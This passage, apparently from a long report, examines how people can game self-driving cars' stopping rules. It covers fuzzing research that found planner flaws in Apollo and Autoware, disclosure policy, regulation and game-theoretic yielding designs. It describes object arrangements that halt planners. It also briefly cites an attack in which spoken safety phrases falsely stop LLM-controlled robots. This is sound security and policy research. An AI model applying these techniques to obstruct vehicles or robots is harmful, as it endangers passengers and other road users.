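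| What the person wants to know | Encounters | Time | What publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the car stops for someone directly in front of it | 1 | 10 minutes | Almost nothing |
| The threshold in one situation | 5, or 45 with misleading results | 50 minutes to 7.5 hours | It saves an afternoon or a day |
| The threshold in 12 situations | 60, or 540 with misleading results | 10 to 90 hours | It saves more work than most people would do |
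| An unusual arrangement of objects that defeats a timeout | Unknown, perhaps thousands | Perhaps never | It may be the only practical way to find out |

### What researchers found in the code

Disclosure matters most for the unusual arrangements. The strongest evidence comes from PlanFuzz, the testing tool Wan and colleagues used to find the flaws in Apollo and Autoware.

To identify needless stops, Wan and colleagues wrote down conditions under which a car should keep driving, based on ordinary driving norms. For example, a car following its lane should keep going if every stationary object is off the road. They recorded 40 simulated drives in eight kinds of situation. Their tool, PlanFuzz, then added boxes, bicycles, vehicles and pedestrians to these scenes and moved them around without breaking those conditions. It kept the arrangements that came closest to causing a stop and varied them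 further.

PlanFuzz measured "closest" using values inside the planner's code, such as how much wider the remaining gap was than the width at which the planner would treat the lane as blocked. Someone at the roadside can see that the car drove on, but not how close the planner came to stopping it.

PlanFuzz found nine flaws in three planners, seven in both Apollo versions and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from ever reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop.

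The tool needed 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. When Wan and colleagues replaced the guidance from the code with random variation, it still found all nine flaws, taking 208 seconds on average. A general-purpose testing tool with neither the guidance nor the driving conditions found none in 24 hours. Hiding the planner's internal values would therefore have slowed the researchers by only a few minutes. But even the random search needed a copy of the planner that could run on a computer. A person on the street has no copy and must arrange real objects for every try, so withholding the software is a real obstacle.

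Wan and colleagues also checked one of the Autoware flaws outside the simulator. They drove a car by hand along a marked lane in a parking lot, with ordinary objects beside the lane, and gave the recorded lidar data to the planner. The planner output a stop command in every frame.

One of the nine flaws was probably a programming error that a patch could fix. The other eight came from deliberate caution, and reducing that caution might cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest safety margins that shrink at low speed, and software that recognises suspicious arrangements of objects. The second would be difficult. Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, told UC Irvine (2022) that vehicles can't distinguish objects left by accident from those left on purpose.

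### Later tests, and what they mean for commercial cars

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of Apollo, 7.0. It found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour in 20,635 simulated tests and traced them to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. Several of these causes left the car standing for no good reason. In one case the car failed to change lanes because the lane centres were 3.88 metres apart and the code allowed at most 3.8. Knowledge of the code again helped to find flaws. In a nine-hour comparison, the full method, which used that knowledge, found ten flaws, while random testing found four.

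Kim and colleagues patched four of the causes and saw no side effects. Some needless stops therefore come from a badly chosen number or a faulty condition, and a company can remove them without making the car less safe. Fixing others requires new algorithms or functions that the software lacks.

Documentation can differ from what the code does. According to Baidu's documentation for its Apollo driving software, a car that stands still for a long time should look for another route. Kim and colleagues found that Apollo lacked this function when a stopped vehicle blocked it near an intersection. Someone who had read only the documentation would have underestimated how long the car could be stuck.

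Open code also helps people who want to repair a flaw. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems with Hypothesis Validation* (2026) describes an Apollo car that had room to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle but stayed behind it because it mispredicted the vehicle's path. The project has since fixed that error publicly. But openness doesn't guarantee repairs. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that vulnerabilities in open-source driving software tend to persist across versions. *Txt2Sce* (2025) found that Autoware still sometimes failed to start when it had a valid path.

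None of these studies shows that a commercial robotaxi has the same flaws. Wan and colleagues had no access to commercial code, but they cite a passenger's video of a Waymo held up for more than ten minutes by traffic cones that were not blocking the road. The screen inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner, but Waymo had not published a cause.

Research on deceiving cars' cameras gives rough, mixed evidence on whether attacks carry over from one system to another. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tried attacks from academic papers on commercial sign-recognition systems. They had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations, though one attack worked every time on certain systems. *Beyond Crash* (2026) found that an attack developed on one driving model still worked on a differently built one, even after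 further training. A company that hides its exact model, or updates it, therefore gets some protection but can't count on it. A planner's flaws may carry over more or less easily than a camera's.

### When more information makes everyone worse off

Even if disclosure adds little for one person, it could harm traffic as a whole. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) uses a road network to show how accurate information can make everyone worse off.

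Six cars have to cross the network, which has two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, where the travel time is 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars using it, and a wide stretch, where it is 50 minutes plus one minute per car. With three cars on each route, everyone needs 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. Now all the drivers learn of a link road that lets them use both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. The link takes 10 minutes plus one minute per car.

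The first driver to switch would take only 81 minutes. But others switch too, until two cars use each old route and two use the link. Four cars then crowd each narrow stretch, and every trip takes 92 minutes. The delay persists because no single driver can save time by changing route if the others stay on theirs.

A known stopping rule could have a similar effect. Each pedestrian who steps out saves a few seconds but delays the cars behind by more than that in total. The drivers in Weller's example did not know about the link until someone told them, but pedestrians can see for themselves that a car stops, so secrecy protects the traffic only while few people have noticed.

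More information can also help people make better choices. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) found in theory that telling applicants more about their priority for a school place does not always improve welfare. But participants in its experiment made fewer mistakes when they had more precise information. A pedestrian who knew a car's stopping distance might make fewer mistakes too.

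*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that whatever makes an automated decision easier to influence fairly also makes it easier to influence unfairly. For example, someone who knows how close to stand to make a car stop can use that knowledge either to cross the road or to hold the car up.

### When is secrecy justified?

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, trace gaming to the use of proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for something a decision-maker can't observe. A lender, for example, uses someone's past payments to predict whether they will repay a loan. Similarly, a self-driving car's planner uses a person's distance from the car's path to predict whether they will enter the road. Distance is easy to measure, but people stand near roads for many reasons other than to cross.

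Bambauer and Zarsky write that designers can make gaming harder by revealing less, collecting more data, making the model more complex, changing it often, or using factors that people can't easily alter. The last option is nearly impossible for a self-driving car. It has to use people's positions, because these determine whom it might hit, and people can change their position more easily than almost anything else about themselves.

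They also consider some gaming valuable because it gives people some control over how others judge them. A pedestrian who steps closer to the kerb to show that they want to cross is using that control, and most drivers would welcome it.

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that governments and companies exaggerate the danger of disclosing decision rules. In their view, disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if the proxy used to make the decision is loosely tied to what matters, people can change it easily, and the change leads to wrong decisions. In many automated decisions, at least one of these conditions fails. For example, someone who pays off debts to improve a credit score may have become a better borrower.

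A stopping rule clearly meets the first two conditions. Distance is a loose guide to intention, and a person can change it by taking one step, whereas paying off a debt takes months.

If someone with no wish to cross stands beside the road to hold up a car, stopping is a mistake. But if the same person steps in front of the car, the danger is real and stopping is right, even though the person is taking unfair advantage of the rule. Keeping the rule secret would not justify a different decision. Most of the documented robotaxi incidents were of this second kind.

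Stopping rules are therefore among the easier automated decisions to game. Anyone on the street can see the main part of a stopping rule at work, so the case for secrecy is weaker than it is for a rule that is hard to see, such as the formula behind a credit score. Secrecy can protect only the parts that rarely show, such as exact margins, exceptions and the conditions on a timeout.

Cofone and Strandburg recommend asking what to disclose instead of whether to disclose. A self-driving car company could explain that its cars yield to people at crosswalks, and how much room the cars need to stop, without publishing every exception in the code. Regulators and researchers may need more detail.

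### Why a driving rule is not like a password

Security engineers generally distrust this kind of secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. On this view, a car that two boxes can stop is defective even if nobody knows about the weakness, and a company that relies on secrecy will have no defence once someone finds out.

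The argument is strong for flaws like those PlanFuzz found, because they can also hold up a car by accident, and secrecy would not protect passengers from that. It can still be reasonable to keep a newly discovered flaw quiet for a few weeks while the company prepares a patch, but there was no simple patch for the eight flaws that came from caution.

The comparison with ciphers is less helpful for the stopping threshold itself. The owner of a stolen password can replace it with any other string, because a password's only purpose is to be secret. A stopping threshold has to keep people safe. If it is too small, the car may hit someone, and if it is too large, the car will hardly move. Suppose the workable values lie between 3 and 6 metres. To the nearest half metre, there are only seven, whereas a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

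A company that changed the threshold often would also have to retest the car each time, and would confuse people who relied on the old value without trying to exploit it. A pedestrian who has learned that cars stop for someone five metres away may step forward too confidently after an update shortens that distance to three.

A car also reveals something about its threshold whenever it uses it. Each time the car stops, bystanders learn that the threshold is at least as large as their distance from the path. Robots that respond to spoken warnings have a similar problem. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes how short safety phrases such as "stop immediately" can halt a robot controlled by a language model when there is no danger. Filtering out such phrases would end the attack, but the robot would also miss real warnings. Keeping the warning words secret would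 be no better, because a bystander who sees an arm caught in the machine has to know what to shout.

Companies have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a decision-maker who fears gaming can either hide the rule or invest in one that is harder to game, and may choose the option that suits it rather than the public. Hiding a stopping rule costs a robotaxi company almost nothing, while redesigning it takes engineers, testing and time.

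## Who needs to know the rules, and what must companies disclose?

Suppose a self-driving car brakes for a person at the kerb and the vehicle behind runs into it. A crash investigator needs the car's record of those seconds. The regulator needs the threshold the planner applied, and the person at the kerb needed only to know whether the car would stop.

The transparency standard IEEE 7001 treats each audience separately. Its draft, described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. The draft sets levels from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a company that said only that its system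 complies would reveal very little.

### Regulators and crash investigators

A regulator needs exact values because a principle such as "keep a safe distance from pedestrians" could mean a threshold of three metres or six. At the lowest level of the draft, certifiers receive a technical specification and evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system. Higher levels can add a simulation, the source code and whatever else certifiers need to repeat the tests. Certifiers have good reason to ask for more than documents, since Kim and colleagues found that Apollo's code lacked a function its documentation described.

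Regulators also need to know about changes to the rules. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2022), then a British government advisory body, proposed a rule of thumb in *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles*. A company should submit a revised safety report if it changes the priorities between its rules in a way that might shift risk between groups of road users, but not if it only adjusts the car's path to save energy. Cutting a crosswalk threshold from five metres to three should presumably count as shifting risk, because passengers would save time while pedestrians would lose some of their safety margin.

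Investigators need logs. At level 1 of the draft standard, the car records its surroundings before and during an accident. Level 2 adds time-stamped sensor data, user commands and the signals sent to the brakes and steering. Level 3 puts the log in a common format and adds the car's main decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for investigators to visualise the data.

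In the crash described above, a level 2 log would show a person 4.5 metres from the car's path and a command to brake. A level 3 log would also show that the car had decided to yield. Investigators would need a level 4 log to learn whether it yielded because the person was within five metres or because the software wrongly predicted that the person would cross. No level records why the person was standing there, although recordings of the same person doing it ten times in an afternoon would strongly suggest that it was deliberate.

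Investigators also need to know what the car should have done. Richard Morris, of the British innovation agency Innovate UK, made this point in a personal response printed in the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019). If a car behaved as its documents describe and the outcome was unacceptable, the company should change the design. If it behaved differently, investigators should look for a fault.

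Most gaming causes no crash, so crash investigators will rarely see it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation wanted companies to be able to explain near misses and other "notifiable events" as well as crashes. It proposed defining these events as departures from the car's published operating principles. But a car that stays still because someone is standing in front of it is probably following those principles. A regulator who wants to know how often people block robotaxis would have to ask companies for that figure separately.

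### Passengers and people on the street

A passenger whose car has stopped needs to know why it stopped, what it will do next and how to get help. The draft standard starts with a user manual at level 1 and an interactive guide at level 2. At level 3 the user can ask the machine why it has just done something, and at level 4 the user can ask what it would do in a different situation.

Level 4 could make gaming easier, because a passenger could find the threshold by asking what the car would do about someone standing at various distances from its path, without having to test it in the street. The company can avoid this by having the car answer in general terms. "I am waiting for the person in front to move away" is enough for a worried passenger. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge the tension between transparency and security, and cite research in which explanations made people overconfident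 in a system.

Surden and Williams (2016) argue in *Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars* that people are safer near machines whose movements they can predict. We predict other drivers largely by imagining what they intend, which works badly for a machine that decides differently. Surden and Williams therefore argue that a self-driving car should move and signal in ways that people outside it readily understand, even if they don't understand its software.

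A car can be predictable to pedestrians without anyone publishing its thresholds. A pedestrian who sees the car slow down early knows what it is about to do, whereas someone gaming the car wants to know what it would do if they took another step. In practice, it is hard to provide the first kind of knowledge without the second, because people can learn a car's rule by watching it slow in the same way every time.

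Pedestrians would also benefit from knowing the car's stopping distance at different speeds. Publishing these distances for real cars would give little help to someone who wants to block one, and it might correct the dangerous belief that self-driving cars can always stop in time.

### Should a self-driving car carry a label?

The public levels of the draft standard start from the principle that people should not mistake an autonomous system for anything else. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation likewise recommended that self-driving vehicles carry clear labels, and that those a human can also drive signal who is driving. It argued that people have a right to know what they are sharing the road with, and that sensors may become too small to show that a car is self-driving. It cites a survey of 4,860 people in Britain, 86% of whom agreed that it must be clear when a vehicle is driving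 itself.

Some carmakers have wanted self-driving cars to be unlabelled. In 2016 the Observer reported that Volvo planned to leave the cars in its London trial unmarked because it expected other drivers to bully them, for example by braking hard in front of them. The Centre recognised this concern and also noted that labels could shift responsibility to other road users. If they are expected to adapt to a labelled car, as they do to a learner driver, its maker may feel less obliged to make the car adapt to them.

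The evidence gives Volvo some support, since drivers in the Dutch experiment accepted shorter gaps when the Prius looked self-driving. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test with 24 pedestrians and found no significant difference in the gaps they accepted. A sample that small could easily miss a modest effect. Neither experiment tested how people behave after living with labelled cars for years.

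Labels also have a safety benefit that is missing from Volvo's argument. If self-driving cars are unmarked, a pedestrian who has learned that they stop may step out in front of a human driver who doesn't. Labels let pedestrians tell which cars are self-driving. They matter most for private cars that look like any other, and least for today's robotaxis, which anyone can recognise by their sensors and empty front seat.

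### Does a display change what pedestrians do?

Some designers want to add an outside display, such as a light or text panel, to tell pedestrians that the car has seen them or is yielding. In *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles*, Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017) tested displays on a van that appeared to drive itself. Pedestrians relied mainly on familiar cues such as the distance to the van. In *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, de Clercq and colleagues (2019) had 28 people in a virtual-reality experiment hold down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. When the car was yielding, they felt safe for more of its approach if it had a display.

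A display can therefore make people more confident, at least in a simulator, but confident people don't necessarily take advantage of the car. If the display lights up only after the car has decided to yield, it may even shorten passengers' delay, because the pedestrian no longer hesitates while the car waits.

A display reading "I am stopping for you" would also help anyone trying to work out the threshold, by removing much of their doubt about whether the car stopped for them or for somebody else. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation worried that companies might use displays to excuse unsafe practices by expecting pedestrians to understand the signals. A pedestrian might also think the signal means the next lane is safe to cross, when a human driver there has not seen them.

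### Britain: principles in public, details in confidence

British officials have discussed disclosure since at least 2018. That year the two Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, asked whether developers should have to publish their "ethics policies", including any value they place on human lives. Of the 115 who answered, 71 said yes, 11 said no and 33 gave some other answer. Supporters mostly expected publication to build trust. The carmakers' trade association replied that such policies would be too abstract to be very informative, and others feared that companies would write them as advertising.

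The question was about ethics, but one answer bears directly on gaming. Charles Fox, whose work with Fanta Camara on unfreezing self-driving cars was discussed earlier, supported disclosure because cars will constantly negotiate with other road users. He described informal talks with a carmaker, known for its assertive and masculine brand, that was interested in having its cars negotiate in a way that matched that brand. If companies sell assertiveness as a feature, pedestrians have a stake in knowing about it. The Law Commissions found no consensus on whether publishing such policies would be useful or feasible.

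In 2022 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation made a more definite proposal, a "Safe and Ethical Operational Concept" that lists constraints on the car's behaviour and ranks them for when they conflict. In its example, avoiding a collision takes priority over passenger comfort, so the car may brake hard for an unexpected object. A reader would learn that the car puts safety before comfort, but not the exact distance at which it stops, such as five metres.

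The proposal is inconsistent about how much to publish. One recommendation would make the whole document public once the vehicle is authorised, while another would publish only a summary. The difference could matter because the full version might state when a car may cross a solid white line to get around an obstacle, and someone could use that information to trap the car.

The public seems to favour fuller disclosure. In the same British survey, 68% preferred that companies publish full details of how their AI systems work, while 12% would let them keep the details private. The question didn't mention that some people might use those details to hold up cars.

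The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects confidentiality more than those respondents might like. Section 42 covers, among other things, information that companies supply under the authorisation and licensing rules. Permission to disclose this information does not normally extend to disclosures liable to harm someone's commercial interests, unless a provision states otherwise or the person disclosing it reasonably considers this necessary for the provision's purpose. An official could therefore release a threshold for a safety reason, but would need to be able to defend the decision.

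The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists ten principles but doesn't specify any distances. The fifth is that self-driving vehicles should behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly, much as Surden and Williams recommended. The department left out explainability and resistance to cyberattack because it considers them better handled elsewhere in the framework. It also reported one respondent's warning that human drivers might drive more aggressively around a vehicle that seemed too cautious.

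These rules are not yet fully in force. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government will then have to publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform. In the Department for Transport's summary of responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026), some respondents wanted companies to report every near miss and minor incident, and one suggested a national database. Such records would reveal more about gaming than a list of collisions, especially if they included incidents in which people kept a car from moving.

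### California, Washington and Brussels

California has long required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which occur when the software hands over control or the safety driver takes it. The British developer FiveAI told the Law Commissions that companies had too much room to interpret the requirement, and that some in the industry considered the reports largely meaningless. The reports are also of little use for detecting gaming, because a car can wait behind a pedestrian for ten minutes without disengaging. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed rules that shift the emphasis to system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking, which would come much closer to recording the effects of gaming.

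Companies' disclosures to the department don't always become public. In January 2022 Waymo sued to keep parts of its permit application and related correspondence secret after someone requested them under the state's public records law. The disputed passages covered topics such as how its cars handle certain emergencies. Waymo argued that they contained trade secrets, and in February a Sacramento court granted a preliminary injunction against their release. The department had the information throughout, so the dispute was only about whether outsiders could check it too.

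Companies that win such disputes may still lose the public's trust. In a press article quoted in Stanford CIS's *Driverless cars are growing in number*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith said the public would be looking to see "whether these companies are trustworthy".

The US federal road safety agency, NHTSA, has relied mainly on crash reports. Its 2021 order, amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, but lets them request confidentiality for the written account of the crash and the software version. These are two of the details an outsider would most need to work out why a car braked. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which companies would submit to more review and reporting.

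Under the European Union's approval rules, the approval authority learns how the car's driving logic works, but pedestrians do not. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does little to change this, because most of its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to vehicles covered by type-approval law. The European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

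### Open code or tiered disclosure?

The MIT Media Lab's *A Future-Forward Proposal for a System of Streets and Autonomous Vehicles* would go furthest. It proposes new traffic rules that favour shared vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and would require companies to make all their code for driving decisions open source, so that anyone could check whether they follow those rules. The software that detects objects or turns the wheels could stay private. The MIT team argues that companies would lose little, because the decision code is a small part of the product.

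But this small part is the planner, which contains the thresholds, exceptions and timeouts that people can exploit. The tool that Wan and colleagues built could find flaws quickly once it had a copy of the planner to run. Open code would give everyone that copy, including researchers who want the flaws fixed, as happened with Apollo. Publishing the code of a trained planner would reveal less, because its behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned from data. Outsiders would also need those numbers, or a working copy to test.

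As a compromise, companies could give the public the principles, regulators the exact values, and researchers controlled access. The draft of IEEE 7001 has no separate group for independent researchers. This is a serious gap because academics found most of the known planner flaws. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation points to APROCONE, a shared platform in the aircraft industry, as a possible model. It lets companies and universities exchange design data while each controls its own intellectual property. A similar arrangement could let approved researchers run a company's planner without taking a copy.

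| Audience | What they need | What it could offer someone gaming the car |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Exact values, working software, notice of changes | Nothing, unless it leaks |
| Crash investigators | Logs that include reasons | Little, if published after a repair |
| Passengers | Why the car has stopped, and how to get help | A way to find the threshold, if the answers are too exact |
| People on the street | Which cars are self-driving, whether they are yielding, how much room they need | Mostly what they can already see |
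| Researchers | Controlled access to a working planner | Details of unusual flaws, if published before a repair |

This arrangement protects the information that is hardest to discover from the street, such as how two bicycles can be positioned to defeat a timeout. It does little to protect the basic stopping threshold, which people can find by watching the cars.

The public would lose the ability to check the regulator's work. Choosing a threshold of three metres rather than six is partly a political decision, because it trades pedestrians' comfort and safety against other people's time, and residents can't debate a threshold they don't know. Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they oversee. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 Max as a warning that this can lead to complacency and serious harm.

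Publishing test results would restore some of this scrutiny without revealing every exception in the code. A regulator could put each company's cars through a standard set of encounters and report how much room they left for pedestrians, their stopping distances, and how often they stood still for no good reason. Residents could then compare companies and object if one had shortened its trips by frightening people at crosswalks.

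## Can a car be designed so that knowing its rule gives little advantage?

Someone who knows that a car stops for anyone within five metres can predict what it will do and hold it in place just by standing that close. Designers can reduce this advantage by making the car's response less predictable, or by keeping the response predictable but reducing what a person gains from triggering it.

### The freezing robot problem

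A cautious machine among people may make little or no progress because it yields to everyone. Camara and Fox credit Trautman and Krause (2010) with naming this the freezing robot problem. It can happen in a crowd where nobody means to obstruct the machine.

Suppose pedestrians reach a crosswalk at random, at an average rate of r per second, and never wait for a car. A car that needs a clear gap of T seconds will wait on average

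w = (e^(rT) − 1)/r − T

seconds. If it needs six seconds and one pedestrian arrives every 20 seconds, it waits about one second. With a pedestrian every two seconds it waits 32 seconds, and with one every second it waits more than six and a half minutes.

At the busiest of these crosswalks, persuading half the pedestrians to let the car go first would cut its wait from six and a half minutes to 32 seconds. A car can therefore avoid freezing without going first every time.

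Deliberate obstruction has been a smaller problem in practice. In their 2018 consultation paper, the Law Commissions cite a trial in which pedestrians knowingly obstructed automated minibuses once every three hours, often enough to be a nuisance but not to stop a bus service.

### Chicken in small steps

In 2018 Fox and colleagues proposed a model called Sequential Chicken, which gives a car a way to win some encounters. The car and the pedestrian choose repeatedly as they approach each other, rather than only once as in ordinary Chicken.

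The model divides each path into boxes, numbered down to 0 where the paths cross. On each turn, both players simultaneously choose to go slow and move one box or go fast and move two. If both are in box 0 or 1 at the same time, they collide and each loses U seconds. Going slow for one turn delays a player's arrival by half a turn.

Suppose a turn lasts one second, U is 100 seconds and both players are in box 3. If both go fast, they land in box 1 and collide. If both go slow, they land in box 2, and from there every combination of moves leads to a collision. They avoid a collision only if exactly one of them slows down, and that player loses half a second. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each slows with a probability of 49.75% and can expect to lose about 50 seconds.

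That expected loss is the value of the position. To solve an earlier position, the software enters this value for each pair of moves that would lead to the later one, and it works backwards in this way to the start. The result is a table of probabilities that the car can consult while driving.

According to Soni and Fox, the probability of yielding on any one turn rises towards one half as the players get closer. The contest ends as soon as one player slows and the other does not. Both then go fast, and the player who did not slow passes first.

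The chance that the car has still not yielded shrinks with every turn but never reaches zero. If the car had a 30% chance of yielding on each turn, there would be a 2.8% chance that it still had not yielded after ten turns. This small chance makes the car a credible threat to other road users, which a car that always yields is not.

### Why the odds can be public

A pedestrian who knows a car's fixed threshold can predict what the car will do next. If the car instead has a random 1-in-20 chance of not yielding at each encounter, the pedestrian can know those odds without knowing whether it will yield this time. As with ciphers under Kerckhoffs's principle, the method can be public, because only the random draw for each encounter has to be secret.

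As in ordinary Chicken, the milder the penalty, the more often the car has to refuse to yield in order to deter anyone. Publishing the odds could even strengthen the deterrent, because people who assume the car always stops would learn that it sometimes doesn't.

However, the result of the random draw must stay hidden until the pedestrian has decided whether to cross. Once a car visibly brakes, the pedestrian can cross safely, so a patient person loses little by waiting for that signal.

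Randomness also works poorly against someone who takes no risk. The person standing four and a half metres from the car's path, with no wish to cross, loses nothing when a car drives on and can try again with the next one. A random rule would make such pranks succeed less often, but it would deter only people who put themselves in the way.

If the penalty is a real collision, even rare refusals to yield would lead a large fleet to hit people it could have avoided. Suppose each car refuses once in 200,000 encounters, the minimum rate given earlier for a deterrent, and the fleet gives half a million rides a week with ten encounters in each. Its cars would refuse about 25 times a week. Most pedestrians would wait, but if one in a hundred stepped out anyway, perhaps because they were drunk or had not seen the car, the fleet would hit one of them about every four weeks.

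### The first test with a real vehicle

In April 2026 Soni and Fox reported the first test of Sequential Chicken with a physical self-driving vehicle and human pedestrians. They used OpenPodcar2, a one-person research vehicle, and limited it to 0.2 m/s. To match that pace, participants had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to roughly 0.4 m/s.

Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings. The number was fixed, so anyone who wanted to leave early had a reason to hurry. The vehicle tracked the pedestrian with a depth camera and estimated when it and the pedestrian would each reach the crossing point. If the two times were too close for one to pass before the other, the vehicle played the game and chose between full and half speed.

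The researchers recorded 5,773 data points, of which 572 were conflicts. Pedestrians won 57% of these and the vehicle won 43%. That split is a poor guide to who would win on a street, because the experimenter kept the contests close by starting the vehicle nearer to the crossing point after a pedestrian won and farther away after a pedestrian lost.

The controller treated a collision as equivalent to losing 100 seconds, but a value of 3 seconds best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour. With that value, the model's estimates of how often they yielded were fairly accurate between four metres and one metre from the crossing point. Closer than a metre, the model predicted that about half would yield on each turn, but nearly all did.

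The 3-second value is too low to reflect how much people want to avoid being run over. The vehicle moved very slowly, and the participants knew that a safety operator was on board. Soni and Fox also suggest that people may have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss, which is much less serious than an injury. Earlier experiments also suggest that the setting matters. Camara and Fox describe a laboratory study in which pairs of people walked towards each other, and participants again behaved as though avoiding a collision was worth about 3 seconds. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, participants behaved as though avoiding a collision was worth an almost unlimited amount of time.

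The experiment shows that the controller runs on a real vehicle and that, under these conditions, people respond to it roughly as the model predicts. It does not show that the controller reduces gaming. To test that, Soni and Fox would have needed a second group of pedestrians facing a vehicle that always yielded.

### Testing the safety operator

The operator made three emergency stops in the 540 crossings by releasing a handle, which cut power to the motors. The participants involved later said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard.

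The printed instructions had told everyone that an operator in the vehicle would abort the crossing if they were in danger. This is a small but direct case of people exploiting a safeguard they had been told about. Three incidents are too few for a reliable rate, and there was no comparison group that had not read about the operator.

Even if a self-driving car decided at random whether to yield, it would keep an emergency system that brakes for anyone directly ahead. A pedestrian who knows about that system can ignore the randomness and rely on the brakes. Randomizing is a credible deterrent only if the car might not stop, and no responsible company would remove the emergency system to make that possible.

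### A smaller penalty

Camara and Fox consider it unethical for a car to occasionally hit people on purpose. They propose replacing this rare, terrible penalty with a mild and frequent one. The car would enter a pushy pedestrian's personal space, which most people dislike enough to avoid.

To work out where this is possible, Camara and Fox ask who can still prevent a collision. A two-metre-wide car travelling at 10 km/h needs 2.2 metres to stop if it responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s². A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes 1.4 seconds to cross the car's width, and the car travels 4.0 metres in that time if it doesn't brake. A pedestrian who steps out when the car is between 2.2 and 4.0 metres away therefore cannot get clear by walking and depends on the car to brake. Camara and Fox call this range the trust zone. When they set the vehicle's speed to walking pace, the zone matched,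 to within 4%, the 1.2 to 3.6 metres that the anthropologist Edward Hall had observed people keeping between them in social situations.

With these values, the trust zone disappears above about 33 km/h, because the car then needs more room to stop than the pedestrian needs to get away. A car can therefore use closeness as a mild penalty only at low speed, since getting close enough to frighten a pedestrian at 40 km/h could also kill them.

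A mild penalty must also be frequent to deter people. If people consider an uncomfortably close approach as bad as losing 20 seconds, the car has to come that close in more than a quarter of encounters to outweigh a 5-second saving. If they consider it only as bad as losing 3 seconds, as in the OpenPodcar2 experiment, coming that close in every encounter would still not outweigh the saving.

Camara and Fox mention other penalties under discussion, including jets of water, the horn and video screens that draw attention to the offender. They acknowledge that engineers have almost no precedent for building systems that deliberately harm members of the public, even slightly and for others' benefit. A court might treat a programmed collision as premeditated.

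Fairness between road users is also a problem. In the model, a player with less to lose from a crash wins more often, so a heavier car gets through sooner. Camara and Fox note that this gives buyers a reason to choose large vehicles and could start an arms race, which governments might have to discourage through taxes.

### Edging through pedestrians

Human drivers make a mild threat when they roll slowly into a crowd on a shopping street. In 2018 the Law Commissions asked whether a self-driving car should ever "edge through" pedestrians like this, which would put anyone who did not move at some risk of injury. They gave the example of people gathered around a casualty in the road. A human driver would understand at once why nobody was moving, but software might not.

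Of the 125 respondents who addressed the question, about 60 were strongly against edging and about 30 argued for it, mostly with limits. These organisations and individuals chose to reply, so the figures do not measure public opinion. The question also specified a chance of injury, so a car that crept forward but reliably stopped short might have met less resistance.

Many opponents of edging were concerned about people who could not get out of the way. According to the Law Commissions' analysis of the responses, the charity DeafblindUK accepted edging only if the sensors would stop the car before any contact. A respondent to a poll by Disability Equality Scotland asked what would happen to a blind person or someone pushing their own wheelchair. Others objected to ranking cars above people. Sustrans, which promotes walking and cycling, wanted self-driving cars to always stop for anyone in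 the road.

Charles Fox gave the strongest support, using the argument behind Sequential Chicken. Wayve, a British developer, expected edging to be necessary in most city centres. FiveAI thought people who failed to move could expect some risk of injury, as they do with human drivers, and stressed that speeds would be low.

The Freight Transport Association would have allowed a self-driving car to edge forward among pedestrians who were moving, but not towards anyone standing still. This would protect people who are injured or frozen with fear, but it would also let anyone block a car by standing still in front of it.

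Many respondents, including the Automobile Association and Cycling UK, wanted the car to hand control to a person inside. That could work in a private car with a licensed driver. But a robotaxi passenger may be unable to drive, and may be the person the crowd outside is threatening.

In 2019, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission left the question open and suggested a forum in which developers and regulators would discuss how road rules apply to self-driving cars and explain to the public how the cars handle conflicts between rules. They published their final recommendations in January 2022, and the summary again includes a forum on road rules.

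### Waymo's more assertive driving

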